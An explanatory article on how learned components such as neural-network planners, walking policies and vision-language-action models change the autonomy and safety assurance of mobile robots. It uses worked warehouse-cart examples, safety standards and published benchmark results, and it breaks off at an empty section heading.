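# How learned AI components change the autonomy and safety of mobile robots

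## How learned software in a mobile robot differs from hand-written software

A mobile robot moves through its surroundings and chooses at least part of its own motion. ISO (2025) defines it in a draft of its robotics vocabulary as a robot "able to travel under its own control". Both definitions cover warehouse carts, legged inspection machines, delivery robots on pavements, planetary rovers and driverless cars. For decades these machines ran almost entirely on hand-written algorithms, which are rules that people wrote for one stated task, such as finding a route across a map. Developers now replace some of those algorithms with learned components, which are pieces of software, usually neural networks, whose behaviour developers fit to data or to trial and error. A learned component can cope with places and tasks for which nobody wrote rules. But it lacks the written specification of correct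 behaviour that safety engineers check software against, and this causes much of the difficulty in letting such a robot work unsupervised.

### From sensors to wheels

A mobile robot's software usually forms a chain of four parts. Perception turns readings from cameras or lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser light) into a description of the robot's surroundings. Localisation estimates where the robot is on a map. Planning chooses a route and then, several times a second, sets a speed and turn rate so that the robot follows the route without hitting anything. Motor control drives the wheels or legs to produce that speed and turn rate.

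Nav2, an open-source navigation package, is a typical chain of hand-written programs. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes a design in which odometry adds up wheel turns and other motion readings into a smooth position estimate, and a second program uses the map to correct the estimate's drift. Sensor readings go into a shared costmap, a flat grid whose cells are marked as free, occupied, unknown, or undesirable because an obstacle is nearby. A planner searches the grid for a route, and a controller converts the route into speeds. When the robot gets stuck, recovery behaviours clear false obstacles from the grid, back the robot up or spin it on the spot, and as a last resort message a human operator. Errors early in the chain affect later steps, because the planner can steer around an object only if perception has put it in the grid.

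The worked examples from here on use an imaginary warehouse cart with a mass of 300 kg and a top speed of 1.5 m/s, about a brisk walk. It takes 0.3 s to react and brakes at 1 m/s², and its camera delivers 10 frames a second. At top speed the cart rolls 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m before the brakes act and another 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m while they act, so it needs about 1.6 m to stop. At that speed it moves 15 cm between frames, and the camera produces 36,000 frames an hour. The safety standard for such a cart is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023).

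### Getting round a pallet with written rules

Suppose someone has left a pallet in an aisle, between the cart and the packing station. A hand-written planner lays a grid over the floor and looks for the cheapest chain of cells from the cart to the goal. The usual method, A* ("A star"), keeps a list of cells to examine and always takes next the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to cell n, and h(n) estimates the cost still to come. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Navigation for Indoor Mobile Robots*, use the straight-line distance for h. No route is shorter than a straight line, so the estimate never runs too high, and for that reason the route on which the search settles is the cheapest one on the grid.

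What "cheapest" means is also written down. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, give the formula by which one of Nav2's planners prices a step from one cell to the next:

cost = d × (1 + w × c / c_max)

Here d is the length of the step, c the cost stored in the cell, c_max the highest cost a cell can have, and w a weight that the engineer sets. Suppose the cart can either squeeze past the pallet on a 4 m route, with 2 m in cells at half the maximum cost, or take a clear 5 m route, which costs 5. With w = 0.5, the tight route costs 2 + 2 × 1.25 = 4.5, so the cart squeezes past. With w = 2, it costs 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, so the cart takes the clear route. Anyone with the formula can predict the cart's choice before it moves.

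The route sets where the cart should go but not how fast. To choose a speed, many robots use the dynamic window approach, which lists the speeds and turn rates the robot can reach in the next moment, projects each a short way ahead, and scores the results on clearance from obstacles, progress to the goal, speed and closeness to the route. Nguyen and colleagues use 63 candidates and four weights, and the robot takes the valid candidate with the lowest total cost. For the cart, an engineer might call a candidate valid only if the stopping distance, 0.3v + v²/2, is less than the free distance to the obstacle. With 1 m free, this limits the cart to just under 1.15 m/s.

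An engineer who dislikes the way the cart passes pallets can therefore trace the behaviour to a cell, a weight or a validity rule, and change only that. Nav2 also lets the engineer draw keep-out zones and speed limits on the map. Engineers can test each piece separately, for example by giving the planner a small map with a known optimal route and checking that it returns that route. Macenski and colleagues report that such unit tests exercise 90% of Nav2's code. They also timed the planner that uses the formula above on 1,000 random trips across a 10,000 m² map, and it took 89 ms per plan on average.

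The whole chain is still hard to predict because its behaviour depends on many interacting settings, which engineers must tune again for each new robot shape and building. The costmap also describes a warehouse poorly. It marks both a pallet and a worker kneeling beside it as occupied cells, without recording that the worker may stand up and walk.

### The same pallet with a trained policy

A policy is a function, here a neural network, that turns sensor readings into the robot's next action. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) tested several policies on the iw.hub, a low warehouse carrier made by Idealworks, and compared them with the company's production software. Each policy receives one colour image of 320 × 512 pixels, a short stretch of the intended route, the goal heading, the current speed, the previous command and about 1,500 numbers carried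 over from the previous step as memory. It outputs a forward speed and a turn rate five to eight times a second. It has no map and does not output the positions of the obstacles it steers around.

The network has 135 million parameters, of which 88 million are in use while the robot drives. An engineer can't learn how the robot handles pallets by reading them, because no single parameter has the role of w. To make the robot pass pallets more widely, the engineer has to change the training data or the training objective, train again, and then check what else has changed, because retraining often alters other behaviour. Idealworks started from NVIDIA's *X-MOBILITY* (2024), a navigation model that learns how scenes change separately from how to act, and trained it further on images of its own research centre. The adapted network was then noticeably worse than before at recognising pallets and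 forklifts in NVIDIA's original test images.

Testing a learned policy means driving the whole robot and counting how often it reaches the goal or collides. On a course where parked robots and dollies blocked the way, the production software reached the goal in every one of about 30 runs. A policy trained only in NVIDIA's simulated environments reached it in 6.7% of runs. Training in a simulated copy of the building raised that to 54.8%, and adding photorealistic versions of the simulated images raised it to 83.3%. The last two policies had scored almost the same in simulation, at 72% and 71%, so only tests on the real robot could show which was better. Even the best policy collided an average of 0.24 times per run on this course, and the robot's separate safety scanner stopped it more than four times per run.

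The production software had lidar and a map while the policy had a single camera, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training software rather than writing it by hand. When the inputs are more equal, the result can reverse. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) compares a trained policy with several hand-written planners in simulated dense clutter, all working from a local costmap. The policy succeeded in 87.3% of attempts and the best hand-written planner shown in 57.4%. The dynamic window approach succeeded in 24.1% and collided in 73.1%. These planners plan only a short distance ahead, which handicaps them in a maze. Neither result shows which kind of software drives better in general.

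A robot can combine learned and hand-written software. *EXACT-MPPI* (2026) distinguishes end-to-end policies, which turn sensor data directly into commands, from designs that keep a conventional planner and learn only part of it. Nguyen and colleagues built a planner of the second kind. Their network chooses among the 63 candidates of the dynamic window approach, after a hand-written check penalizes the invalid ones. In ten runs in a static setting, it followed the route more closely than the hand-written rule, with an error of 6 cm instead of 10 cm, but took 36 seconds instead of 32. An engineer can read the check to see what makes a candidate invalid, but can't see why the network prefers one valid candidate to another.

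### How training produces behaviour

Supervised learning fits a network to examples labelled with the right answer. For a person detector, people draw a box around everyone in many thousands of images. A training program then adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. The program minimises the average loss over all the examples, which can be low even if the network does badly on a few of them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that such methods favour common cases at the expense of rare ones and can rely on accidental clues; one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If nearly everyone in the cart's training images is standing, a detector can score very well and still miss the kneeling worker.

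Imitation learning uses the same arithmetic, with an expert's action as the right answer. The expert may be a person or a program. Nguyen and colleagues used A* as the expert for a second network, which chooses the next of eight neighbouring cells, and collected 114,726 examples from 984 planned routes. The best version agreed with A* on 85.77% of single steps and completed 91.94% of whole routes. After six more passes through the data, agreement had fallen by one percentage point and completed routes by six. Each step starts where the last one ended, so one wrong move can lead the network into positions that few of the expert's examples cover. The expert's omissions also carry over. The program that Idealworks used as its expert drives at a constant 1 m/s and never brakes at the goal, so the policy that copied it reached the goal at full speed.

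In reinforcement learning there is no right answer to copy. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and collects a reward, and the training program makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Abi Hana and colleagues used this as their last stage, to train a second network that corrects the imitation policy and, among other things, stops at the goal. Thirty-two simulated robots practised for 440 rounds of 45 seconds, or 176 robot-hours. The designers wrote the reward themselves:

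| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal, at each step | −1 × distance |
| Pointing in the direction required at the goal, at each step | weight of 2 |
| Reaching the goal | +2,000 |
| Collision | −1,000 |

The table assigns rewards and penalties but, unlike a specification, forbids nothing. Counting only the last two rows, an attempt earns a positive reward on average if its chance of success exceeds one in three, and the penalty for distance also discourages waiting. At the end of training, with the random variation that training adds to the commands, 79% of finished attempts reached the goal and 21% ended in a collision. Late in training, the robot improved by arriving sooner rather than by colliding less.

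### Learned does not mean general

Whether a component is hand-written or learned is separate from how many tasks it handles. A narrow component does one task, while a general one does many, including some it wasn't specifically trained to do. The grid search is hand-written and narrow. A person detector is learned but also narrow, since it only finds people in images. A vision-language-action model is learned and general. It is a network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements.

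The vocabulary of the field encourages the confusion. Abi Hana and colleagues call one of their policies a "Generalist" because it drives two types of robot. It still only drives to a goal, so in the sense used here it is narrow. (In simulation it also reached the goal less often on the iw.hub than the policy trained for that robot alone, by 5 to 22 percentage points.)

Training and generality cause different safety problems. Trained software lacks the readable rules of hand-written software, whatever its task. Generality increases the number of situations in which somebody must judge whether the robot behaved correctly. An engineer can still define what counts as a miss for a person detector and count the misses, but the list of tasks to test for a robot that accepts any instruction has no obvious end.

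### Autonomy and the terms of safety engineering

ISO's current vocabulary (ISO, 2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and adds that its degree depends on the quality of decisions and on independence from people. That is too loose for someone who has to approve a robot. A more usable definition specifies where, for how long and on which tasks the robot works without a person. One cart may shuttle along a single closed aisle all night without help, while another roams the whole building but needs a person every forty minutes. Ranking them on one scale would hide these differences, which the approver needs to know. Autonomy in this sense does not require learning, since a cart that follows a painted line can run alone for months if nothing blocks the line.

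The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the robot is meant to be safe. For the cart, it might be moving loads between storage and packing on dry, level indoor floors, in aisles at least 2.5 m wide, with the lights on and only trained adults on foot nearby. A visiting child or a wet loading ramp would be outside this domain.

A *safety function* is a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. The cart's most important safety function is stopping for a person, while choosing the shorter aisle is not a safety function. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five *performance levels* for how reliably a safety function must work. According to BSI (2023), the British standards body, the required level depends on a risk estimate that combines the probability and severity of harm. A dangerous failure is one that prevents the function from working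 when required or makes it less likely to work.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, on average | At worst, one in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

The 2023 revision of the standard calls these figures average frequencies, but safety equipment makers such as IDEC and Schneider Electric, in *Performance Level (PL)*, still present them as probabilities. According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the new term changes nothing technically.

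Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of a hundred carts, each working 5,000 hours a year, would reach a million hours in two years, so at that limit it could have one such failure every two years. At ten frames per second, a cart's camera produces 36 billion frames in a million hours, and a person detector that was wrong on one frame in a million would make 36,000 errors. Most would be harmless, because nobody is in the way or because the next frame corrects them. Still, an accuracy that is excellent by the standards of machine-learning papers can be far too low for a safety function.

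A *safe state* is a condition the robot can enter when something goes wrong, without creating a new danger. The cart can easily reach one by standing still with its brakes on, provided it does not block a fire exit. But a legged robot that cuts its motor power may fall on someone, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway risks being hit from behind.

### The missing specification

Conventional safety assurance depends on written requirements. The National Academies list the usual steps: analyse the hazards, assess the risks, develop mitigations, specify safety requirements, design the system to meet them, verify and validate it, maintain and monitor it, and document the result. The fourth step produces the written requirements, and the later steps refer back to them. ISO defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that the requirements have been fulfilled, so the requirements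 must be precise enough to check.

The route from the grid search must cross no occupied cell, and no other route on the grid may have a lower total weight. A tester can check both conditions on any map, including maps the programmer never imagined. For the learned person detector, the requirement "find every person" is easy to write, but nobody can translate it into a condition on pixel values. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

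Hand-written navigation software has no complete specification either. Macenski and colleagues report that the developers of Nav2's default planner chose one of its central cost values by experiment, and no document defines good behaviour for a whole robot in a busy aisle. The difference between learned and hand-written software is therefore smaller for a complete robot than for a single component. Some difference remains, because when a cart running hand-written software clips a pallet, an engineer can usually find the rule or setting responsible, correct it, and state what the correction covers.

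A learned component's safety on inputs that fall between its training examples depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two examples should get an answer between theirs. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting this assumption. For example, a worker in a grey jacket, kneeling against a pallet in grey plastic wrap, may fall between the images labelled "person" and those labelled "pallet", and an engineer cannot tell by inspecting the network which answer the cart will act on.

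## Choosing which functions to learn

An engineer who replaces a hand-written function with a learned one loses a specification that testers could check, so the replacement makes sense only where the hand-written version falls short. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a compromise, because rule-based methods are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better. The balance differs between functions, even within the same robot.

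### Recognising objects and people

A hand-written detector has to define its target in terms of measurements. One example comes from the BARN Challenge, a yearly contest in which small wheeled robots cross tightly packed obstacle courses. In 2025 the organisers added moving obstacles, which were disc-shaped robots 33 cm across, each with a cylinder on top, travelling at up to 0.5 m/s. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, the report on that year's contest by Xiao, Xu and colleagues, describes the detector that the University of Virginia's team wrote for these obstacles. It groups lidar points into clusters, keeps the roughly circular ones and matches them from one scan to the next. A cluster counts as a moving obstacle only if it keeps moving and its size and speed stay within set bounds.

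An engineer can read and test each of these rules, but the rules fit only the obstacles in the contest. The worker kneeling beside a pallet is neither circular nor moving, so this detector would treat the worker as background. Rules for people would have to cover every posture, garment and load.

A detector trained on hand-drawn boxes takes a camera image and outputs its own boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The engineer still has to choose the score above which the robot acts, and a lower threshold misses fewer people but raises more false alarms. If the warehouse cart's detector raises a false alarm on one frame in a thousand and processes 36,000 frames an hour, the cart would brake unnecessarily 36 times an hour. Requiring three detections in a row would filter out some of these errors, but a fold of plastic wrap that resembles a person in one frame usually still does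 a tenth of a second later. False alarms would therefore be more frequent than the one in about 28,000 hours expected if errors on successive frames were independent. The rule also delays braking by 0.2 s, which adds 30 cm to the 1.6 m the cart needs to stop.

With labels, the cart can drive round a pallet at once but wait for a person to move, and it needs to call an operator less often about a blocked aisle. Labels matter more where an operator is hard to reach. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables to inspect them. The vehicle has no satellite positioning and poor communications, and it uses neural networks to label the parts of its sonar images.

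### Judging terrain

A robot that leaves level floors must also judge whether the ground ahead will support it. The usual hand-written method builds an elevation map, a grid with one height per cell, and scores possible footholds or paths on it. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how such maps failed on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Snow had so little texture that stereo cameras could not measure its distance, which left the map empty. A shiny metal floor appeared as a trench, and overhanging branches as tall obstacles. Deep snow and soft vegetation looked solid. When the feet slipped, the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, so new measurements went into the wrong cells.

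Engineers can write rules for any one of these failures, but only if they foresee it. To avoid the problem, many earlier controllers used no vision outdoors and sensed the ground through the robot's feet, which is robust but slow.

Miki and colleagues instead trained a network to combine the two kinds of information. Its inputs are height samples from the elevation map around the robot and readings from the joints and body. The network keeps a memory from step to step and produces an internal estimate of the terrain, which a policy uses to compute a target position for each joint. They trained it in simulation in two stages. First, a "teacher" policy learned to walk by reinforcement learning, with perfect information about the simulated ground. Then a "student" learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from a map corrupted with noise, bias and gaps. Nobody had to label anything, because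 the simulator provides the true height of every point.

To measure what vision added, the researchers compared this controller with an earlier learned one that walks by feel. They tested each controller on wooden steps between 12 and 36.5 cm high, ten times per height. The older controller's success rate fell at 20 cm, where the front legs began to catch on the edge, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. The new controller also walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice as fast as the older one. When the robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid, its foot sank in, and the network then revised its terrain estimate.

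ANYmal then walked a 2.2 km mountain trail with 120 m of climbing in 78 minutes. A hiking planner estimates 76 minutes for people. The robot did not fall, and it stopped only so that its handlers could refit a loose shoe and swap batteries. The controller takes a desired velocity as input, so a person or another program still has to choose where the robot goes.

### Planning a path through clutter

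Grid search finds the best route on a map and is difficult to improve on where the robot has room. Hand-written planning gets harder when the gaps are only slightly wider than the robot. Planners usually pad every obstacle by a safety margin, and the University of Virginia's team found this margin to be one of the most critical settings in the 2025 contest. The robot clips corners if the margin is too small, and stops if the margin is so large that the planner can't find a way through.

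A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won the 2024 contest with a learned planner called LiCS. It takes a lidar scan and a nearby goal point from an ordinary A* route, and outputs a forward speed and a turn rate. The team trained the network to copy the algorithm that had won the year before. Because such examples cover a narrow range of situations, the team added random noise to the algorithm's commands while recording, so that the examples also included recoveries from small errors. On the physical robot, the team added a geometric check that slows, turns or reverses the robot if the commanded motion would hit something.

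The BARN Challenge offers a rare comparison of different kinds of planner on the same robot, with the same lidar and a top speed of 2 m/s. In the simulated round, each planner makes ten attempts at each of 50 unseen courses. A collision scores zero. A successful run scores the time the course would take at top speed divided by the actual time, capped at 0.5. A 10 m course would take 5 s at top speed, so a 10 s run scores 0.5 and a 20 s run scores 0.25. *ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge* lists the scores, including those of six reference planners supplied by the organisers.

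| Planner | Kind | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT, winner of the 2026 finals | hand-written | 0.498 |
| LiCS, winner of the 2024 finals | learned | 0.476 |
| LfLH, reference planner | learned | 0.435 |
| e2e, reference planner | learned | 0.408 |
| RRSL, winner of the 2025 finals | hand-written | 0.356 |
| APPLR-DWA, reference planner | mixed | 0.305 |
| E-Band, reference planner | hand-written | 0.283 |
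| Default dynamic window approach, reference planner | hand-written | 0.166 |

Among the reference planners, the learned ones score highest. The mixed planner uses learning only to adjust the settings of the dynamic window approach, and it scores almost twice as high as the same approach with default settings. But the best hand-written entry beats all the reference planners, so the skill and effort behind a planner matter at least as much as whether it is learned or hand-written. Simulation scores are also poor predictors of results in the real contest. RRSL came seventh in simulation in 2025 and then won the finals with seven successes in nine counted runs.

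The latest finals took place in Vienna in June 2026, on courses made of cardboard boxes with a few centimetres of clearance. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, by Xiao, Xu and colleagues, reports the results. Seventeen teams entered the simulated round and four competed in the finals, all with hand-written software. IN2BOT, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, won with 7 successes out of 9. Its planner follows an A* route, sorts the lidar points by direction to find gaps, and sets the speed by graded rules based on how near the obstacles are. It took about five times as long as a person driving the robot by remote control. The second team had 5 successes out of 9, but radio interference cut it off from its robot for most of its session on the last course, so the ranking partly reflects luck.

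According to the organisers, such precise manoeuvring favours hand-written planners because engineers can explain, debug and fine-tune them. The results suggest that the robots depended on this fine-tuning. Before the timed runs, each team attempted each course without adjusting anything, and only 1 of these 12 attempts succeeded. A robot that needs an expert to retune it for every new arrangement of boxes is not ready to work unsupervised in a space this tight.

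No learned planner took part in these finals, so the results do not show that learned planners lose. KAIST qualified again in 2025, but illness kept its team out of the finals. Learned and hand-written planners last competed on real courses in 2024, when the learned planner LiCS won with 6 out of 9. According to the report of the same title on that round (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), LiCS completed all ten runs on the first two courses and failed all five on the hardest. A hand-written planner that struggled elsewhere got through the hardest course three times. The rules also bar graphics processors from the robot, which excludes the largest networks. The organisers expect learning to help more with camera input, rough ground and crowds than with courses built from cardboard boxes.

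### Controlling legs

The main hand-written method for controlling legs is model predictive control. Many times a second, the controller uses equations for the robot's body to predict how it would move under different forces or joint commands. It selects the best sequence, carries out the first step and starts again. Boston Dynamics' legged robots have historically used this method, according to the company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*. Its four-legged Spot robots have walked more than 250,000 km in places such as factories and Arctic mines, much farther than the robots in any research result below. They may have walked some of that distance with a mixed controller, because release 4.0 of Spot's software combines model predictive control with reinforcement learning, according to the company's *Reinforcement Learning with Spot*.

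Early versions of the method needed a lot of help from engineers. In 2018, MIT's Cheetah 3 trotted using a simplified model of its body and a fixed schedule for when each foot touched the ground (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). By 2025, a controller on the four-legged HOUND robot worked out its own foot contacts while trotting and rearing up. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) reports that a standard algorithm running on a free physics simulator can control a full-sized humanoid in real time. These controllers still depend on accurate information about the ground. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SSR* that height maps built from lidar suffer from delay, drift and hidden areas, and that hand-written methods for placing feet rely on conservative assumptions.

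Yu and colleagues trained a walking policy for a humanoid that uses no map. Fifty times a second, the policy receives a depth image of only 36 × 36 pixels, a short history of 72 body readings and a velocity command. It outputs target positions for 21 joints. Training used 4,096 simulated robots on one graphics card. The reward has parts for following the command and for moving like a person, and a third part concerns where the feet land:

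ρ = 1 − (points under the sole that the ground supports) / (all points under the sole)

reward = exp(−(ρ_left + ρ_right)² / σ)

Here ρ is the unsupported share of a foot, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as that share grows. Two fully supported feet earn the maximum of 1. A reward given only at touchdown would provide the policy with little guidance on how to swing a foot, so during training a second network predicts where each swinging foot will land, and the reward uses the expected ρ at that spot. Without this prediction, the simulated robot corrected its feet late and landed closer to edges. Like the warehouse carrier's reward, this one discourages bad footing but does not forbid it.

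On the real robot, the policy climbed stairs in all 20 attempts and descended them in all 20. It crossed a 90 cm gap, wider than any in training, in 17 out of 20 attempts. It also completed a 1.3 km route through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a reset. Twenty attempts is a small sample for judging safety, because a robot that fell on one staircase in ten would still climb 20 in a row about 12% of the time. According to the paper, strong sunlight on shiny surfaces can also distort the depth image, and the camera only faces forward.

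Other recent results support this. *SOLO* (2026) describes a humanoid with a single depth camera that walked a continuous 1.5 km outdoor route and climbed more than 100 stairs in one go. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), one policy takes a four-legged robot over stairs, hurdles, gaps and fallen branches, reaching peak speeds of 6 m/s when it drops down from obstacles. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports speeds above 5.2 m/s, more than triple the maximum of Spot's default controller. However, this compares a research policy with a commercial product, whose maximum speed may not be the fastest that hand-written control could achieve.

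*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of moving a robot that has wheels on its feet. With its legs held still, the robot could not climb stairs. With a policy trained on rough ground, it succeeded at least 90% of the time on steps of up to 23 cm. This shows how much moving the legs helps, but not how much learning helps, because the test included no hand-written leg controller. A second policy, trained on flat ground, reached the same success rate only on steps of up to 7 cm, and the researchers used the two policies on different sections of a route.

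Learned skills can be even narrower. The humanoid in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) has separate policies for stairs, platforms, running and general walking, and it comes to a standstill before switching between them. A person or another system must recognise which policy the ground ahead requires, which gives the engineer a new function to assess.

### Proposing paths on Mars for a hand-written checker

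The engineer also has to decide how to connect the learned component to the rest of the software. In the most cautious arrangement, the learned component proposes an action and a hand-written algorithm checks it. This suits NASA's Perseverance rover, since nobody can rescue it and its processor is slow. The rover drove about half of its first 2.2 km using its hand-written planner, ENav. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) reports that on difficult ground ENav often failed to find a safe path even where one existed, and operators on Earth had to take over.

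ENav considers paths about 6 m long, each made of a turn on the spot followed by two arcs. With 14 possible turns and 11 choices for each arc, there are 1,694 paths. A program called ACE calculates whether the rover's body and wheels would clear the terrain, and it must run every 25 cm, or 24 times per path. Each run takes 12 ms on a processor like the rover's, so checking every path separately would take about eight minutes. ENav therefore sorts the paths by how quickly they lead to the goal and checks the quickest first. If the quickest paths all cross rocks, the rover may have to stop while the search continues.

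Daftry and colleagues changed only how the paths are sorted. Their network takes the height map and outputs eight maps of the same area, one for each compass heading, that give each cell a predicted probability of collision. To generate training data, they ran ACE on simulated Mars-like terrain. They trained the network on 9,500 examples and kept 2,500 for validation, on which it reached 95.1% accuracy. The new planner, MLNav, adds the predicted collision risk to the cost of each path and sorts the paths again. ACE then checks them in sorted order, as before, and the rover drives only along a path that has passed.

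In simulation, the researchers ran both planners on the same 1,500 terrains, separate from those used in training. On the more difficult ones the results were:

| Measure | ENav | MLNav |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that reached the goal | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Extra distance compared with a straight line | 25.4% | 20.4% |
| ACE runs per planning cycle | 377 | 283 |
| Planning cycles that needed extra checking | 20% | 7.1% |

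The difference in completed drives is within the margin of error, so at this stage the benefit was mostly saved computation. Both planners had to make at least 275 ACE runs per cycle, which hid part of the saving. Without that minimum, ENav needed 216 runs and MLNav needed 90, the equivalent of checking fewer than four paths. The researchers then used the saved time to consider a more varied set of paths, and the share of completed drives rose to 78.8%.

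MLNav also cut the number of ACE runs on two stretches of real Martian ground rebuilt from Perseverance's images, from 284 to 43 on one and from 271 to 28 on the other. Part of this saving probably comes from dropping ENav's 275-run minimum, since both of ENav's figures are close to it. On easy simulated ground, dropping the minimum cut ENav's runs from 275 to 74, and adding the learned sorting cut them to 39. The network takes 125 ms to run, but on a faster computer than the rover carries. All of these tests took place in simulation.

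The most important safety result is that no simulated drive failed by breaking a safety constraint. Every failed drive either timed out or ended because the planner found no path. A network that ranks paths badly wastes time, but it can't send the rover over a rock that ACE would reject. This protection still depends on the accuracy of the height map that ACE receives. When the researchers extended the paths to 9 m, the share of completed drives fell to 59.9%, which they attribute to errors in distance measurement and wheel slip that grow with distance from the rover.

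### Replacing a module or the whole chain

LiCS also has a checker, but its network outputs a single command, so the robot has to slow, turn or reverse if the checker rejects it. MLNav outputs a ranked list of paths, and the rover tries the next one when ACE rejects a path. In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026), by Cai, Mao and Lebiere, a non-learning controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a defined set of safe states.

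Replacing one module gives the learned component more influence, because later modules accept its output without checking it. If the person detector misses someone, for example, the planner gets no indication that a person is there. ANYmal's controller also replaces a single module, using a conventional elevation map and following a velocity command from a separate source. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes a variant for machines whose motion is hard to express in equations, in which a network predicts the result of each action and a conventional optimiser chooses among them.

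This arrangement is useful because the data passed between modules keeps a defined meaning. Engineers can feed the walking controller a false map and watch what it does, as Miki and colleagues did with the foam block. They could also switch between lidar and stereo cameras without retraining, because both produce the same kind of map.

The third arrangement maps sensor data directly to motion, as in the humanoid of Yu and colleagues. This avoids map-building errors and lets the network use details that a map would discard, but it gives engineers no intermediate result to check. During training, the humanoid's network also learns to reconstruct the height of the ground near its feet. An engineer could display that reconstruction, but its accuracy would not prove that the policy uses it. The humanoid also still needs a velocity command from outside the network. Models that take instructions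 in ordinary language extend this arrangement to the choice of task.

### Criteria for choosing

The decision to learn a function depends largely on whether engineers can specify it, where training data would come from, how serious an error would be, and whether its output is easy to check.

| Function | Can engineers specify it? | Source of training data | Cost of an error | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
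| Recognising people | no | images labelled by hand | injury | none for "nobody is there" |
| Judging terrain | partly | true ground heights in a simulator | a fall or a stuck robot | foot contact, after the step |
| Planning a path | yes, on a given map | an existing planner or checker | delay if a checker follows, otherwise a collision | geometric test |
| Controlling legs | partly, as a reward | trial and error in a simulator | a fall | none for a whole stride |

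Learning adds little when engineers can specify a function and the hand-written version is fast enough. The warehouse cart's route planning is one such function. Grid search is enough because the aisles are at least 2.5 m wide, so the cart seldom encounters the centimetre gaps found in the contest.

Training data is easiest to get when a program can produce the right answers. This explains much of the progress on legged locomotion and terrain perception, although a simulator's answers are correct only for its simulated ground, which differs from real ground. No comparable program exists for the person detector, and images of people kneeling behind pallets are scarce because the situation is rare.

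The last two criteria are related, because an easy check can turn a dangerous error into a delay, as it did for the rover. Engineers can then use a network that is wrong fairly often. Without such a check, the robot is wrong as often as the network is. The cart can't easily confirm that an image contains no person, but a laser scanner can confirm that the floor ahead is empty, which is a stricter condition and enough for deciding when to stop. The learned detector then only has to decide how the cart should treat an object the scanner has found. A wrong label still matters, because a cart that mistakes the kneeling worker for a pallet may try to squeeze past.

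## Using general-purpose models that follow instructions

With a narrow component such as ANYmal's walking controller, someone else must decide where the robot should go and what it should do there. A general-purpose model can make some of those decisions. For example, if someone tells the warehouse cart to fetch the blue crate that the morning shift left near the packing station, the model has to identify the crate, choose a route and determine when the job is finished. Engineers then don't have to build a separate component for each errand.

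### From a sentence to a movement

A vision-language-action model usually begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text to answer questions about images. Developers then train it further on recordings of robots at work, each containing camera images, an instruction and the robot's movements. This second stage is imitation learning with the instruction as an extra input. The first stage matters because robot recordings are scarce. A network that has processed thousands of pictures of mops may recognize one in a kitchen even if no robot in the recordings touched one.

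While the robot runs, the model divides each camera image into small squares and converts every square into a list of numbers. It also converts the words of the instruction and often the robot's own readings, such as joint positions. The layers of the network mix these lists, so the numbers for "blue crate" come to depend on the squares that show one. The model uses the mixed lists to compute an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that often covers about a second. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk, takes new images and repeats the cycle.

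Some models predict movements the way a language model predicts words. They divide the range of each movement into steps, often 256, and predict one step after another. For the cart's speed range of 0 to 1.5 m/s, one step would be about 6 mm/s. Other models start from random numbers and correct the whole chunk over several passes until it forms a plausible movement, which suits fast, smooth motion. For a robot arm, each movement in the chunk typically consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

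Chunks save computation, but the robot acts on an old image while it carries out each chunk. If the cart followed a one-second chunk at top speed without taking a new image, it would roll 1.5 m before the model could react to someone stepping into the aisle. It would then need another 1.6 m to stop.

### Putting a slow model above a fast controller

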